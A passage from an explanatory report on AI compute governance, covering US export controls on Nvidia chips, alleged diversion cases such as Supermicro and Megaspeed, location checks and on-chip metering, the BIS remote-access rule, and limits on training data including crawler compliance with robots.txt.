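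The policy became much less steady in 2025. In April the Trump administration told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell even the H20 to China, which halted sales. In July it said it would grant the licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 per cent of its revenue from those sales. In December President Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, with the government taking 25 per cent. The H200 does arithmetic as fast as an H100, so its total processing performance is more than six times the H20's.

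By December 2026 the administration still allowed H200 sales case by case, Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. But Nvidia had told investors it had stopped selling them. It had earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in the region in the three months to October. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips remained off limits.

China's government can also keep chips out. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to answer questions about security risks in the H20, just after Washington had agreed to let sales resume. In September the *Financial Times* reported that the regulator had told large technology companies to stop buying another Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market. In January 2026 Reuters reported that customs authorities had told agents not to bring in H200s. A legal sale therefore needs permission from both governments, and Beijing has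 its own reason to refuse, because imported chips take sales from the Chinese chipmakers it wants to build up.

### The Supermicro indictment

In March 2026 American prosecutors unsealed an indictment of three people connected with Supermicro, including one of its founders. The prosecutors allege that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of Supermicro servers in 2024 and 2025 as an intermediary for buyers in China. At least $510 million of those servers allegedly went to China within a few weeks in the spring of 2025. The indictment does not charge Supermicro itself, and prosecutors have to prove their allegations.

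The $510 million is about a fifth of the total, but it is a minimum for a short period, so some of the other four-fifths may also have left Southeast Asia. Prosecutors say the defendants used false documents and deceived the people who came to inspect the servers. If that is true, the inspections failed because the inspectors relied on what the holder of the servers chose to show them. The alleged involvement of insiders also matters because Nvidia and BIS rely on server builders, among other companies, to check buyers further down the chain.

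Prosecutors in Taiwan make similar claims in a smaller case. In August 2026 they charged nine people over 74 servers containing Blackwell chips, worth nearly $40 million, The Business Times reports. They accuse the group of working with an Nvidia employee and Supermicro staff. Huang had argued in 2025 that diversion was implausible because a Blackwell system weighs nearly two tonnes and nobody could put one in a backpack. According to the indictment, the group moved the servers using forklifts, sea and air freight, and trucks. A server's weight makes it hard to steal but is little obstacle to a buyer who has taken delivery and can hire a freight company.

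### Megaspeed

The Megaspeed case shows how long each possible response to suspected chip diversion takes, though no court has found that the company diverted any chips. Megaspeed began in 2023 as an offshoot of a Chinese gaming company and became the largest buyer of Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. It and its affiliates had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware by November 2025, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in Head Topics' *Megaspeed Blacklisted by US for Nvidia Chip Diversion Suspicions*.

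Nvidia vets its customers. In the spring of 2025, four of its executives described the process to Gregory Allen, then a researcher at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. They said that Nvidia checked whether customers had enough electricity to run the chips, where they were incorporated, who was funding them and whether they had Chinese owners. The Business Times reports that buyers of high-end servers must also accept in-person inspections and certify how and where they will use the servers. Only about three dozen of Nvidia's 42,000 employees worked on export compliance. Nvidia's questions are sensible before a sale, but Nvidia can't tell from the answers where the chips will be a year later.

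The US Department of Justice's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026) gives the official timeline. The Commerce Department, which includes BIS, opened its investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. In June 2025, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents visited Megaspeed with Singaporean officers and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. The statement announced no charges against Megaspeed, although it reported 17 defendants in six other chip-smuggling investigations.

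BIS added Megaspeed and six related companies to the Entity List on 23 November 2026, some 17 months after Nvidia had decided to stop selling to Megaspeed. Senator Pete Ricketts asked why this had taken so long, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). BIS acted because of a "significant risk" that the companies were, or would become, involved in diversion. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) notes that BIS does not claim in the rule that a diversion took place. BIS will now presume that it should deny any licence to supply the listed companies. Megaspeed says its business is lawful and complies with American export controls. Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, calls the listing of its Singaporean subsidiary a mistake and denies that the subsidiary ever diverted restricted chips, according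 to Fakti.bg's *Nvidia scandal widens*.

A supplier can act faster than a government because it needs no proof to refuse a customer. But the *New York Times* found shipping records showing that more than $800 million of equipment containing Nvidia chips reached Megaspeed in about the eight months after the block. The newspaper concluded that Nvidia had at times ignored its own list. The length of the supply chain may also have contributed. Nvidia can refuse its own sales at once, but builders and distributors can still sell the servers they already own, so a block works only if they observe it too.

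Neither list recovers the chips Megaspeed already has. The company will find it harder to get American parts, but its installed servers can keep running, and the roughly 50,000 chips that Nvidia could not find at Megaspeed's sites remain unaccounted for.

### Checking location by signal delay

Investigators would have an easier job if a chip could prove where it was. Satellite positioning doesn't work well here, because the signals are too weak to get through data centre walls and are easy to fake. A better method uses the speed of light. No signal can travel faster than about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if a server sends a message to a chip and receives the reply *t* milliseconds later, the signal has gone there and back in that time, and

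greatest possible distance = 300 × *t* ÷ 2 = 150 × *t* kilometres

Suppose a trusted server in Singapore contacts a chip that should be just across the border in Johor, and the reply takes 2 milliseconds. The chip must be within 300 kilometres of the server. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres away, and a reply from there would take at least 17 milliseconds, so the chip can't be there. The officials still don't know which building it is in. Servers in other places can narrow the area, because the chip must be within range of all of them.

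Real signals are slower than this limit. Light in an optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, cables rarely run straight, and the chip needs time to prepare its reply. Each extra millisecond of delay adds 150 kilometres to the chip's greatest possible distance. Delays can therefore make a chip that is where it should be seem too far away, but they cannot make a distant chip seem closer.

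The server also has to verify that the right chip answered. Many recent chips contain a secret cryptographic key that can sign a reply. The server sends a new random number each time, so nobody can prepare the signed reply in advance. But if somebody managed to extract the key, a machine near the server could answer in the chip's place. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) relays a warning that well-resourced adversaries could make a chip appear to be in a permitted location.

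Voltgrid News also cites an estimate from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that the method is accurate to about 20 miles at best. This is too coarse to tell neighbouring data centres apart but usually good enough to tell Malaysia from China. The check cannot show who is using a chip, and a chip that is disconnected from the internet will not respond. A missing response could mean smuggling, a broken server or a chip stored in a warehouse, so someone would still have to inspect in person.

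The cost looks small. IAPS estimates that a worldwide system would need 100 to 500 trusted servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. Grunewald's colleagues estimated that the necessary update to the chips' built-in software would cost under $1 million. Developers have demonstrated the method on H100s, using ordinary cloud servers. Even if these cost estimates are ten times too low, the system would cost far less each year than the value of the servers allegedly diverted in the Supermicro case.

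### What Nvidia has deployed

Nvidia's own tool, Fleet Intelligence, lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips when BIS audits them. It already runs on more than 100,000 data centre GPUs. If all 100,000 were B200s, they would amount to 250,000 H100e, about 1 per cent of the world stock that Epoch AI had counted by the spring of 2026. Nvidia announced on 30 November 2026 that it would require the tool for "neoclouds" (companies whose main business is renting out GPUs) outside the United States.

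The customer installs a program on its servers to collect data about the chips and send it to a service that Nvidia runs. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) explains that the tool works with three generations of chips but provides cryptographic proof of a chip's identity only for the newest two, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. Nvidia has not specified how audits will verify location, when the requirement will begin or what will happen to customers who refuse. Until it does, the tool's ability to help honest customers report their chips is clearer than its ability to catch dishonest ones.

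### Licences and meters on the chip

Unlike a location check, a usage licence would take some control away from the chip's possessor. The chip would start with an allowance of operations and count down as it worked. When the allowance ran out, the chip would stop or slow down until it received a new licence, signed with a key that only the licensor held. The licensor could therefore stop or slow a chip remotely by withholding a new licence. The chip would include a random number in each licence request so that nobody could use the same licence twice.

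An allowance of 3 × 10²¹ operations would last an H100 about three months at 40 per cent utilisation, and the seller could refuse to renew the allowance if the chip had been diverted. Metering might also help to enforce thresholds on training, but a count from one chip cannot show whether it was used to train a model alone or with 3,000 others. Regulators would need to know which chips were used together and combine their counts.

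*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates 20 mechanisms by how close they are to use, on a scale of "currently deployable", "near-term", "requires R&D" and "speculative". The billing records that cloud companies already keep are in the first category, and identity checks on cloud customers are in the second. On-chip metering falls in the third, because nobody has built a working prototype. The survey compares three designs:

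- One would spread about 10,000 small security blocks across the chip, each of which could switch off essential circuits. At under 40,000 transistors a block, they would use at most 400 million of an H100's 80 billion transistors. The number of blocks provides redundancy, but each one is physically exposed.
- Another would put a separate processor inside a tamper-proof enclosure, where it would monitor everything entering and leaving the AI chip. This is easier to protect, but creates a single point of failure and may slow the chip down.
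- The cheapest would reuse the counters that H100s already have for operations, memory use and power. These exist for debugging, and the survey judges them the weakest against a determined opponent because the chip's own software can reach them.

One estimate cited there is that development would take 18 months to four years, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use. On that estimate, even if chipmakers had begun in 2026, metering would not be widespread until between 2031 and 2034. The survey argues that the aim should be hardware that reveals tampering, as the seals on nuclear material do, because no chip can resist every attack by a state that has it in a laboratory. That standard is sensible, but it brings back the need for inspectors to check the hardware.

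### Objections

Nvidia has argued that its chips have no "kill switches" or backdoors and should not have any. A mechanism that lets a government disable a chip could also let a hacker or a hostile state disable it. Supporters of location checks reply that a chip can sign a message without giving anyone the power to switch it off. The objection therefore doesn't apply to location checks, but it applies fully to usage licences, which are designed to let an outsider stop the chip. A stolen signing key or a trade dispute could then shut down the servers of lawful users, such as hospitals, as well as those of smugglers.

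Chinese officials questioned Nvidia over concerns that the H20 could be tracked or shut down remotely. The technical reply is the same, but it will not persuade a government that expects American agencies to add features later. Nvidia worries about losing such customers. In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman compares chip controls with the satellite rules he voted for in 1998, which led foreign manufacturers to market satellites without American parts. The comparison is a fair warning about the long run, but for now buyers who reject American AI chips have far fewer good alternatives than satellite buyers did, because Chinese firms make so few good chips.

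A similar dispute arose in the 1990s, when privacy advocates opposed the Clipper chip, an encryption device that would have given American investigators a way to read private messages. Their concern also applies here, because once a device has to report to an authority, the authority can demand more information or extend the rule to more devices. A delay check is fairly unintrusive, since it reveals only a rough location and not the data the chip is processing. Fleet Intelligence collects more, and Nvidia has not said whether BIS will receive its data outside audits. A law could reduce the risk by limiting what the check collects and applying it only to data centre chips.

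In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could do it. They put nothing in writing, and Foster has an interest in tracking being feasible. Eight months later, Nvidia decided to impose its own tracking tool on customers. This is better evidence that some form of tracking is feasible, although it does not prove that the tracking would withstand a determined smuggler.

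### The Chip Security Act

Foster's bill, the Chip Security Act, would make the Commerce Department require a security mechanism for advanced chips sent abroad. The version introduced in May 2025 set a deadline of 180 days, and the version that a House committee passed in March 2026 allowed a year. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, notes that the later version let the department choose among several mechanisms, including location checks by signal delay and periodic inspections. Rehman, who has no legal training, points out that "periodic" does not mean unannounced. A company that knows when the inspectors are coming can prepare, so a department that chose inspections alone could satisfy the law without learning much.

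The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reports that by November the Senate had added the bill and two related measures to its version of the annual defence bill. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the Match Act would restrict chipmaking equipment. The White House had commented on the measures without endorsing them. On 3 December the last congressional leader whose approval was needed agreed to include all three in the final package, according to people who spoke to Eastland. Congress still had to pass the package, but it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

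The March text applies to chips that someone exports, re-exports or transfers within a foreign country. If that wording stays, millions of chips already abroad will need no security mechanism until someone re-exports or transfers them, and smugglers have no reason to report doing so.

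## Can access to rented chips be controlled?

A company that the United States would not allow to buy a chip can still train a model on it by renting it. A developer in Shanghai, for example, could open an account with a data centre in Malaysia, send its code and training data over the internet, and download the finished weights a few months later. Location trackers on the chips would not detect this, because the chips would stay in the building where their owner declared them.

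American rules left access to rented chips largely uncontrolled until 16 November 2026, when BIS released "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors". This is an interim final rule, which takes effect before the agency considers public comments. Since 19 November, it has required a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre abroad that gives Chinese companies more than a small amount of computing power.

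### Use without possession

Tenants use rented chips remotely while the chips stay in the data centre, so the operator can end a tenant's access at once by closing an account. If the closure was a mistake, the operator can easily reopen the account the next day. A regulator can therefore reasonably ask for a suspension on weaker evidence than it would need to seize a server.

But a tenant whose account is closed can carry on training at another data centre if it has downloaded the latest saved copy of the weights. Developers save these copies at intervals during training in case the hardware fails.

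Renting chips is also harder to notice than shipping them, because only data crosses the border and customs has nothing to inspect. The group in the Taiwanese case allegedly needed forklifts, ships and trucks, whereas a tenant needs a registered company and a way to pay. If an operator closes one front company's account, the people behind it can register another company. The operator has little reason to ask who its tenants are, because it earns money from each of them.

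### Renting before the rule

In October 2023, BIS barred unlicensed exports of advanced chips to third countries for any entity headquartered in China or Macau. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) describes May 2026 guidance confirming that the rule covers Chinese companies' subsidiaries anywhere in the world. A Chinese firm's subsidiary in Singapore therefore needed a licence to buy even one H100, but it could rent thousands without one. BIS had advised cloud companies that its rules did not cover computing services because the provider ships nothing to the user, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

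There were some narrower limits. Crowell & Moring's *U.S. Department Of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* (2025) explains that in May 2025 BIS drew attention to controls on people who export chips or help to train a model knowing that the model is for a Chinese company. When Washington opened a route for H200 sales to China in January 2026, it made the sales conditional on customer checks and safeguards on remote access, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. Oddly, this meant that a buyer in China had to control who used its H200s remotely, while a data centre in Malaysia could rent much better chips to the same people.

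The Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggested that Washington might have left this route open on purpose. Renting lets the American government see what Chinese companies are doing, keeps business with American providers, and gives the United States access it can withhold later. The first benefit is doubtful. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* says that providers do not publish how much compute Chinese companies rent and, as far as its author knows, do not report it to the government either.

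In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report those training large models that could help with cyberattacks. It had not finalised the rule when the Biden administration left office a year later. IAPS, the think tank that produced the cost estimates for location checks, has since asked for checks on the identity and ownership of companies that rent chips.

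### What the rule requires

Suppose a data centre company in Germany orders new Nvidia servers, and some of its tenants are Chinese. The supplier needs a licence if it knows that the site provides, or will provide, more than 12 million "aggregate TPP" to companies covered by the rule. Aggregate TPP is the sum of the chips' total processing performance scores. A company is covered if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists 24 such countries, including China, Russia and Iran.

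Most law firms' summaries refer to covered companies in the plural, which suggests that BIS will add their chips together. Three Chinese tenants with 300 H100s each would then put the German site over the limit. Katten describes the limit as if it applied to a single company, so operators have reason to ask BIS which reading is right. The operator can't avoid the limit by splitting a tenant's chips between two buildings, because the rule also counts "linked data centers", which pool their computing or share workloads, even if they are connected only digitally.

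The computing can be provided "to or for" a covered company. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that "for" includes a tenant from another country that trains models for a Chinese company, helps to train them, or provides models to one. Read literally, this could cover a French start-up that rents 1,000 H100s and sells its model to a customer in Beijing.

BIS expects the supplier to obtain evidence of the data centre's own customer checks, including whether anyone in a covered country directly or indirectly owns or controls a tenant. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes this as due diligence "two layers deep", since a chip supplier has to know its customer's customers. If the data centre can't or won't answer, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping. This presumption is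 the most useful part of the rule, because a data centre operator that doesn't answer may lose its order.

Duties continue after delivery. If the German company later starts renting a Chinese tenant more computing than the limit allows, BIS treats the change of use as a transfer within the country, which needs authorisation even though the chips do not move. WilmerHale notes that the operator can be liable even if it did not help import the chips, and that data centres run by American companies abroad are not exempt. Sellers must warn recipients about this, according to a second article in the National Law Review (2026).

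Operators that already provide "significant" computing to covered companies must get a licence by 17 February 2027, 90 days after 19 November, or face future export restrictions. The rule doesn't define "significant", though A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) says it is reasonable to expect the 12 million limit to apply. BIS will judge applications case by case but has not said on what grounds. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) adds that nobody knows what happens to an operator that applies in time but gets no licence.

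The rule makes an exception for "commercial recommender systems", the software that ranks products in an online shop or videos in a social media feed. The supplier has to report the arrangement, and the system must not generate new content. Katten found a contradiction, because the rule's preamble allows operators serving such systems to continue for only 90 days without a licence.

The same rule separately requires licences for Malaysia and the four other countries with a high risk of diversion, whoever the tenants are. Exporters must file monthly reports on the exempt shipments to American-headquartered companies, naming the parties, their ultimate parents, the product and the quantity. Those reports would give BIS part of a chip registry, but the required details do not appear to include serial numbers, so an inspector could not match a report to particular chips. The rule also formally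 abolished the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, including its control on exports of model weights.

### How much computing is 12 million TPP?

An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, and 12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 is just under 758. A tenant can therefore have 757 H100s without a licence requirement, but not 758. With Nvidia's newer B200, the limit falls between 333 and 334 chips. At 40 per cent utilisation over a year, which is about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds, 758 H100s perform

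758 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.4 × 3.15 × 10⁷ ≈ 9.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

This is just below the 10²⁵ FLOP at which the EU's extra requirements begin. Training the hypothetical model with 100 billion weights would take under eight months, while a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, a size the largest runs had passed by 2025, would take more than ten years. The limit therefore excludes a frontier training run by a wide margin, but allows adjusting somebody else's open-weight model or running about twenty copies of a large one on three dozen chips each.

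The calculation assumes 16-bit arithmetic. An H100 is twice as fast at 8 bits but has the same TPP, so a tenant that managed to train entirely at 8 bits with the same utilisation could reach 10²⁵ FLOP in a little over six months without crossing the limit.

The AI Diffusion Rule would have let each customer receive 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, more than twice the new figure, but that allowance applied to shipments of chips, not rented access. Under guidance from May 2025, exporters were supposed to look carefully at data centres above 10 megawatts. 758 H100s draw slightly less than 1 megawatt, at 10.2 kilowatts for every eight chips. Satellite images and electricity meters will not reveal a cluster of that size inside a large commercial data centre, so enforcement near the limit depends on the operator's records.

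The limit also applies to each data centre, not to a tenant's total. A Chinese developer could rent 750 H100s from each of ten unrelated operators, for a total of 7,500. If it trained one model across all ten sites, using the distributed methods Rahman describes, BIS might well say that the sites were linked. But each operator would see only its own 750 chips and could honestly report that it was below the limit.

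### Doubts about BIS's authority

Congress gave BIS power over exports, re-exports and transfers of goods, software and technology. Renting out a chip is none of these in the ordinary sense, and WilmerHale finds it unclear whether the law supports every part of the rule. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would extend export controls to remote access, apparently because it thought it needed the power. Representative Michael Lawler, who introduced the bill, told Congress that physical export controls do not apply to remote access, according to Associated Press' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). A company challenging the rule in court could cite both BIS's support for the bill and Lawler's statement.

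BIS has sharpened the dispute by claiming that some renting was already illegal. It says the 2023 phrase "for an entity" covered exports on behalf of a Chinese company that would be a data centre's only or main remote user, with more than half of its computing. It now encourages companies that broke this requirement to report themselves. The National Law Review article calls this "regulatory prestidigitation", and the complaint has some merit, because BIS had told providers for years that selling computing capacity was not an export.

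The bill would matter most for data centres inside the United States. Chips installed in Virginia have not been exported, so the new rule does not restrict a Chinese company that rents them. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* (2026) expects BIS to clarify this, but a clarification may not be enough. The Carnegie Endowment explains that a sale to a company operating in the United States is not an export that BIS can license, even if the company has a foreign parent.

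Li (2026) reports in *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access* that the House passed the bill by an overwhelming majority in mid-January 2026. The Senate had not voted on it ten months later, and the bill is not among the three chip measures that congressional leaders agreed in December to put in the defence bill. If the Senate does not vote before this Congress ends in January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

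### What the rule could change

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated in October 2026 that rented chips abroad would supply about 24 per cent of China's computing power by the end of the year and 31 per cent by the end of 2027. About three-quarters of this capacity was in Southeast Asia, according to UA.News' *US tightens oversight of remote access to AI chips*. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* gives the institute's estimate as the equivalent of 1 million H100 chips rented in 2026, rising to 2.8 million by the end of 2027.

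ChinaTalk's own estimate for November is that rented chips made up about a fifth of China's supply, down from more than a third in April, although it had changed its model in between. It argues that the share understates the importance of renting, because rented chips tend to be in the kind of large clusters that frontier training needs. The rented share of computing suitable for such training is a third, or about 1.2 million H100e.

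Its claim that the rule gains six months refers to America's lead in computing power, and the effect on models could be much smaller. The Institute for Progress puts the American advantage in training compute at about 16 to 1, and the lag of the best Chinese models at 6.5 months. A ratio of 16 is four doublings, or roughly 1.6 months of lag per doubling. If China lost a third of its usable compute, the ratio would rise to 24 to 1, a little over half a doubling, and the lag would grow by about a month. This arithmetic is crude. The institute itself believes distillation has helped Chinese developers keep up, and a developer that can copy less may need more compute.

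These estimates also assume that BIS refuses licences and enforces the limit. ChinaTalk is not confident that it will. The Treasury and the National Security Council directed the writing of the rule, but the Commerce Department has to carry it out. BIS expects about a hundred more licence applications a year. If a hundred operators accounted for all 1.2 million H100e, each would be renting out 12,000 on average, so a small number of decisions could have a large effect.

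Nvidia had begun to set its own conditions. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule* reports that the company warned buyers about their legal exposure and required its partners to provide 51 per cent of their services to non-Chinese clients. This would help a partner meet the 50 per cent test that BIS reads into the 2023 control, but it would not keep the partner within the new limit. An operator with 10,000 H100s could rent 4,900 of them to Chinese tenants and meet Nvidia's requirement while providing more than six times what the rule allows without a licence.

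Host countries stand to lose business, and Malaysia is the most exposed in Southeast Asia. Data centres and cloud projects made up 35.2 per cent of the investment it approved in the first nine months of 2026, according to The Straits Times' *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026). The Malaysian bank CIMB calculated a worst case in which operations stop for six months and a quarter of the capacity under construction is delayed. Economic growth could then be 0.19 percentage points lower in 2027. The second finance minister, Amir Hamzah Azizan, said "We will comply" in The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*. UA.News' *Malaysia urges data centers to comply with US AI chip rules* reports that the trade minister, Johari, wants the US to explain how the rule treats services to third parties.

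Malaysia also has reason to fear refusing. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that Commerce says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and could respond with import restrictions. Analysts quoted in The Business Times' *US chip curbs tilt Malaysia’s data centres towards American giants* (2026) expect demand to shift to American cloud companies, which need no licence to bring chips into Malaysia. The rule may therefore protect part of the market share that, according to Carnegie, open access was meant to preserve.

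### Checking without reading the customer's work

Tenants would object if an inspector could read their training data or copy their weights. The inspector can instead check compliance with much of the rule from the operator's business records.

| What the inspector wants to know | Where to look | What could escape notice |
|---|---|---|
| How much computing the site has | Purchase records, serial numbers, electricity use | Chips at a linked site |
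| How much each tenant has | Logs of which chips the operator assigned, invoices | Chips the tenant rents elsewhere |
| Who the tenant is | Contracts, company registers, bank payments | An owner hidden behind a nominee |
| What the tenant is doing | Power use and network traffic over time | The purpose of the work |

An inspector who saw only the invoices could miss a tenant that exceeded the limit. A tenant with 758 H100s for a full year and a tenant with 1,500 for six months would each pay for about 6.6 million chip-hours, but the second would have nearly twice the permitted computing power during its contract. The inspector needs the logs to see how many chips the tenant had at once.

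A tenant's pattern of chip use can give a rough idea of what it is running. A large training run tends to keep many chips busy together for weeks, while the load on a chatbot usually rises and falls with its users' day. But training a recommender system can look much like training a language model, and an operator that relies on the recommender exception may have to rely on the tenant to say which it is. To prove it, the tenant might have to show its code, which is the bundling problem that Trask and colleagues describe. Patterns of use also wouldn't reveal that a tenant from a permitted country was training a model for a Chinese client. Only a contract or a payment would show that.

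An American inspector has no automatic right to enter a data centre in Johor or Frankfurt. When BIS agents visited Megaspeed, they went with Singaporean officers. The US government can stop the next delivery of chips without anyone's permission, which is a serious threat to an operator that plans to expand but not to one that already has all the chips it wants.

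## Can training data be counted and withheld?

A data centre operator can enforce a limit on rented chips because it knows how many each tenant has and can cut a tenant off. Training data is much harder for a regulator to control. The hypothetical model with 100 billion weights learned from 10 trillion tokens of text, which take up 40 terabytes at roughly four bytes a token. Anyone with access could copy that text onto a few large hard drives.

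Some training data is very hard to get. A developer can collect a newspaper's free articles overnight but may never see its subscriber records, although both are files on the same company's servers.

### Who holds the data

| Kind of data | Who holds it | What stops a second copy |
|---|---|---|
| Public web pages | The website, and every archive or crawler that has visited it | Very little |
| Paywalled and licensed works | Publishers, subscribers and licensees | Passwords, contracts and copyright law |
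| Private user and company records | The company that collected them | Computer security, privacy law and self-interest |
| Paid expert work | The developer that paid for it, and often a contractor | Contracts and secrecy |
| Machine-generated text | Whoever ran the model, and customers who received its answers | Terms of service and limits on accounts |
| Sensitive scientific data | Laboratories and specialist databases | Access rules, until somebody publishes the data |

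Public web pages are the hardest training data to take back. A site can block crawlers (programs that fetch web pages automatically), but it cannot remove its old pages from C4, a collection of web text from April 2019. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) reports that C4 and two similar collections, RefinedWeb and Dolma, have each been downloaded at least 100,000 times.

A paywall keeps out the public, but a dishonest subscriber can still copy every article she can read. Private records are safer because the company that collected them can train on them without showing them to anyone. Paid expert work, such as solutions a developer hires chemists to write, is also private, but the chemists keep their knowledge and can write something similar for a competitor. A provider of machine-generated text loses control of each answer as soon as a customer receives it.

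### The cost of keeping data private

Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, in *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data* (2020), analyze what happens when many firms can use the same data at once. If two makers of driverless cars have each recorded a million miles of driving and they swap recordings, both can train on two million miles. Society gains when data spreads, but a firm may hoard its data for fear that a competitor will use it to take the firm's customers.

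In the model in Jones and Tonetti's "Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data", the outcome is close to the best possible if consumers own the data about themselves, because a consumer can sell the same data to many firms and hold back what she wants to keep private. The outcome is much worse if data sharing is banned.

This conclusion suits some kinds of data better than others. The model treats data as a by-product of people buying and using things, which describes location records and chat logs well. But somebody has to pay for a newspaper investigation or a chemist's solutions, and fewer will be produced if free copying means that nobody pays for them. The model also includes the loss of privacy from sharing data but omits other harms, such as what a stranger could do with data about dangerous viruses.

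### Why a token count reveals so little

The holder of a text can count its tokens with a simple program. An outsider who knows how much compute went into a model can also estimate how many tokens it read, by reversing the rule of thumb for training compute:

tokens read = training compute ÷ (6 × number of weights)

For the hypothetical model, 6 × 10²⁴ ÷ (6 × 10¹¹) gives 10¹³, or 10 trillion tokens. This figure includes repeats, so the developer could have had 10 trillion different tokens, or 1 trillion used ten times each. Developers also choose the proportions of different sources, and often use more of the best material late in training. Two collections of the same size can therefore produce very different models.

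The total number of training tokens can be a poor measure of what a model has learned. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several models on 550 billion tokens each, after removing text related to dangerous biology from some of the training sets. They made up the difference by repeating a little of the remaining text. The models differed greatly in what they had learned about the biology, despite their identical token counts.

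Outsiders have few other clues to how much data a developer has. Storing text takes almost no electricity compared with training on it, and a dataset sent over the internet bypasses customs, as does remote use of chips. A regulator could ask the developer for a count, but would need access to the files to check it.

### Asking crawlers to stay away

The oldest way to withhold a public page is a file called robots.txt, which a website uses to tell crawlers which pages they may fetch. It dates from 1994, and compliance is voluntary. If a crawler ignores the file, the site's server sends the page anyway.

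Longpre and colleagues studied how these requests changed after companies began collecting web text for chatbots. They examined about 14,000 web domains that supplied text to the C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma collections. These included the largest sources in each collection and 10,000 domains chosen at random from those that appear in all three. They used monthly snapshots from an internet archive to track each site's robots.txt file and terms of service from January 2016 to April 2024.

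In mid-2023, about 1 per cent of the tokens in the three collections came from sites whose robots.txt files fully barred at least one of the AI organisations in the study. By April 2024, the share had risen to between 5 and 7 per cent. Among the largest sources, it rose from under 3 per cent to between 20 and 33 per cent, and news sites accounted for much of the increase. Terms of service restricted about 45 per cent of the tokens in C4, far more than robots.txt files did.

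These numbers overstate what any one developer lost, because a site counted as restricted if it shut out a single organisation. Sites that barred OpenAI held 25.9 per cent of the tokens in C4's largest sources, compared with 9.8 per cent for sites that barred Google's AI crawler. The gap may partly reflect which companies site owners had heard of. Longpre and colleagues also found that 4.5 per cent of websites had barred crawler names that Anthropic does not recognise, but not its actual crawler, ClaudeBot. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) found that 64.1 per cent of the robots.txt files in its sample contained only rules for all crawlers.

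In *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025) tested whether crawlers obey the requests in a robots.txt file, using a busy website at Duke University. They posted three increasingly strict versions of the file for two weeks each. The first asked crawlers to wait 30 seconds between pages, the second allowed most of them into only one part of the site, and the third barred most of them from every page. The table gives the percentage of each crawler's behaviour that complied.

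| Crawler | Operator | 30-second wait | One part only | Full ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClaudeBot | Anthropic | 48.0 | 100 | 100 |
| GPTBot | OpenAI | 63.4 | 30.5 | 100 |
| PerplexityBot | Perplexity | 93.3 | 90.0 | 20.2 |
| Applebot | Apple | 84.1 | 44.4 | 4.3 |
| Bytespider | ByteDance | 39.8 | 0 | 2.8 |

Averaged across all types of bot, compliance fell from 62 per cent for the wait to 26 per cent for the full ban. Some of the failures may come from impostors, since any program can call itself Applebot. The trial covered only one site, and its results are weak evidence about crawlers that pose as ordinary browsers. Even so, they are consistent with the earlier research summarised in *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025), in which the major AI crawlers generally complied. A site owner can reasonably expect robots.txt to stop Anthropic's and OpenAI's crawlers, but not all others.

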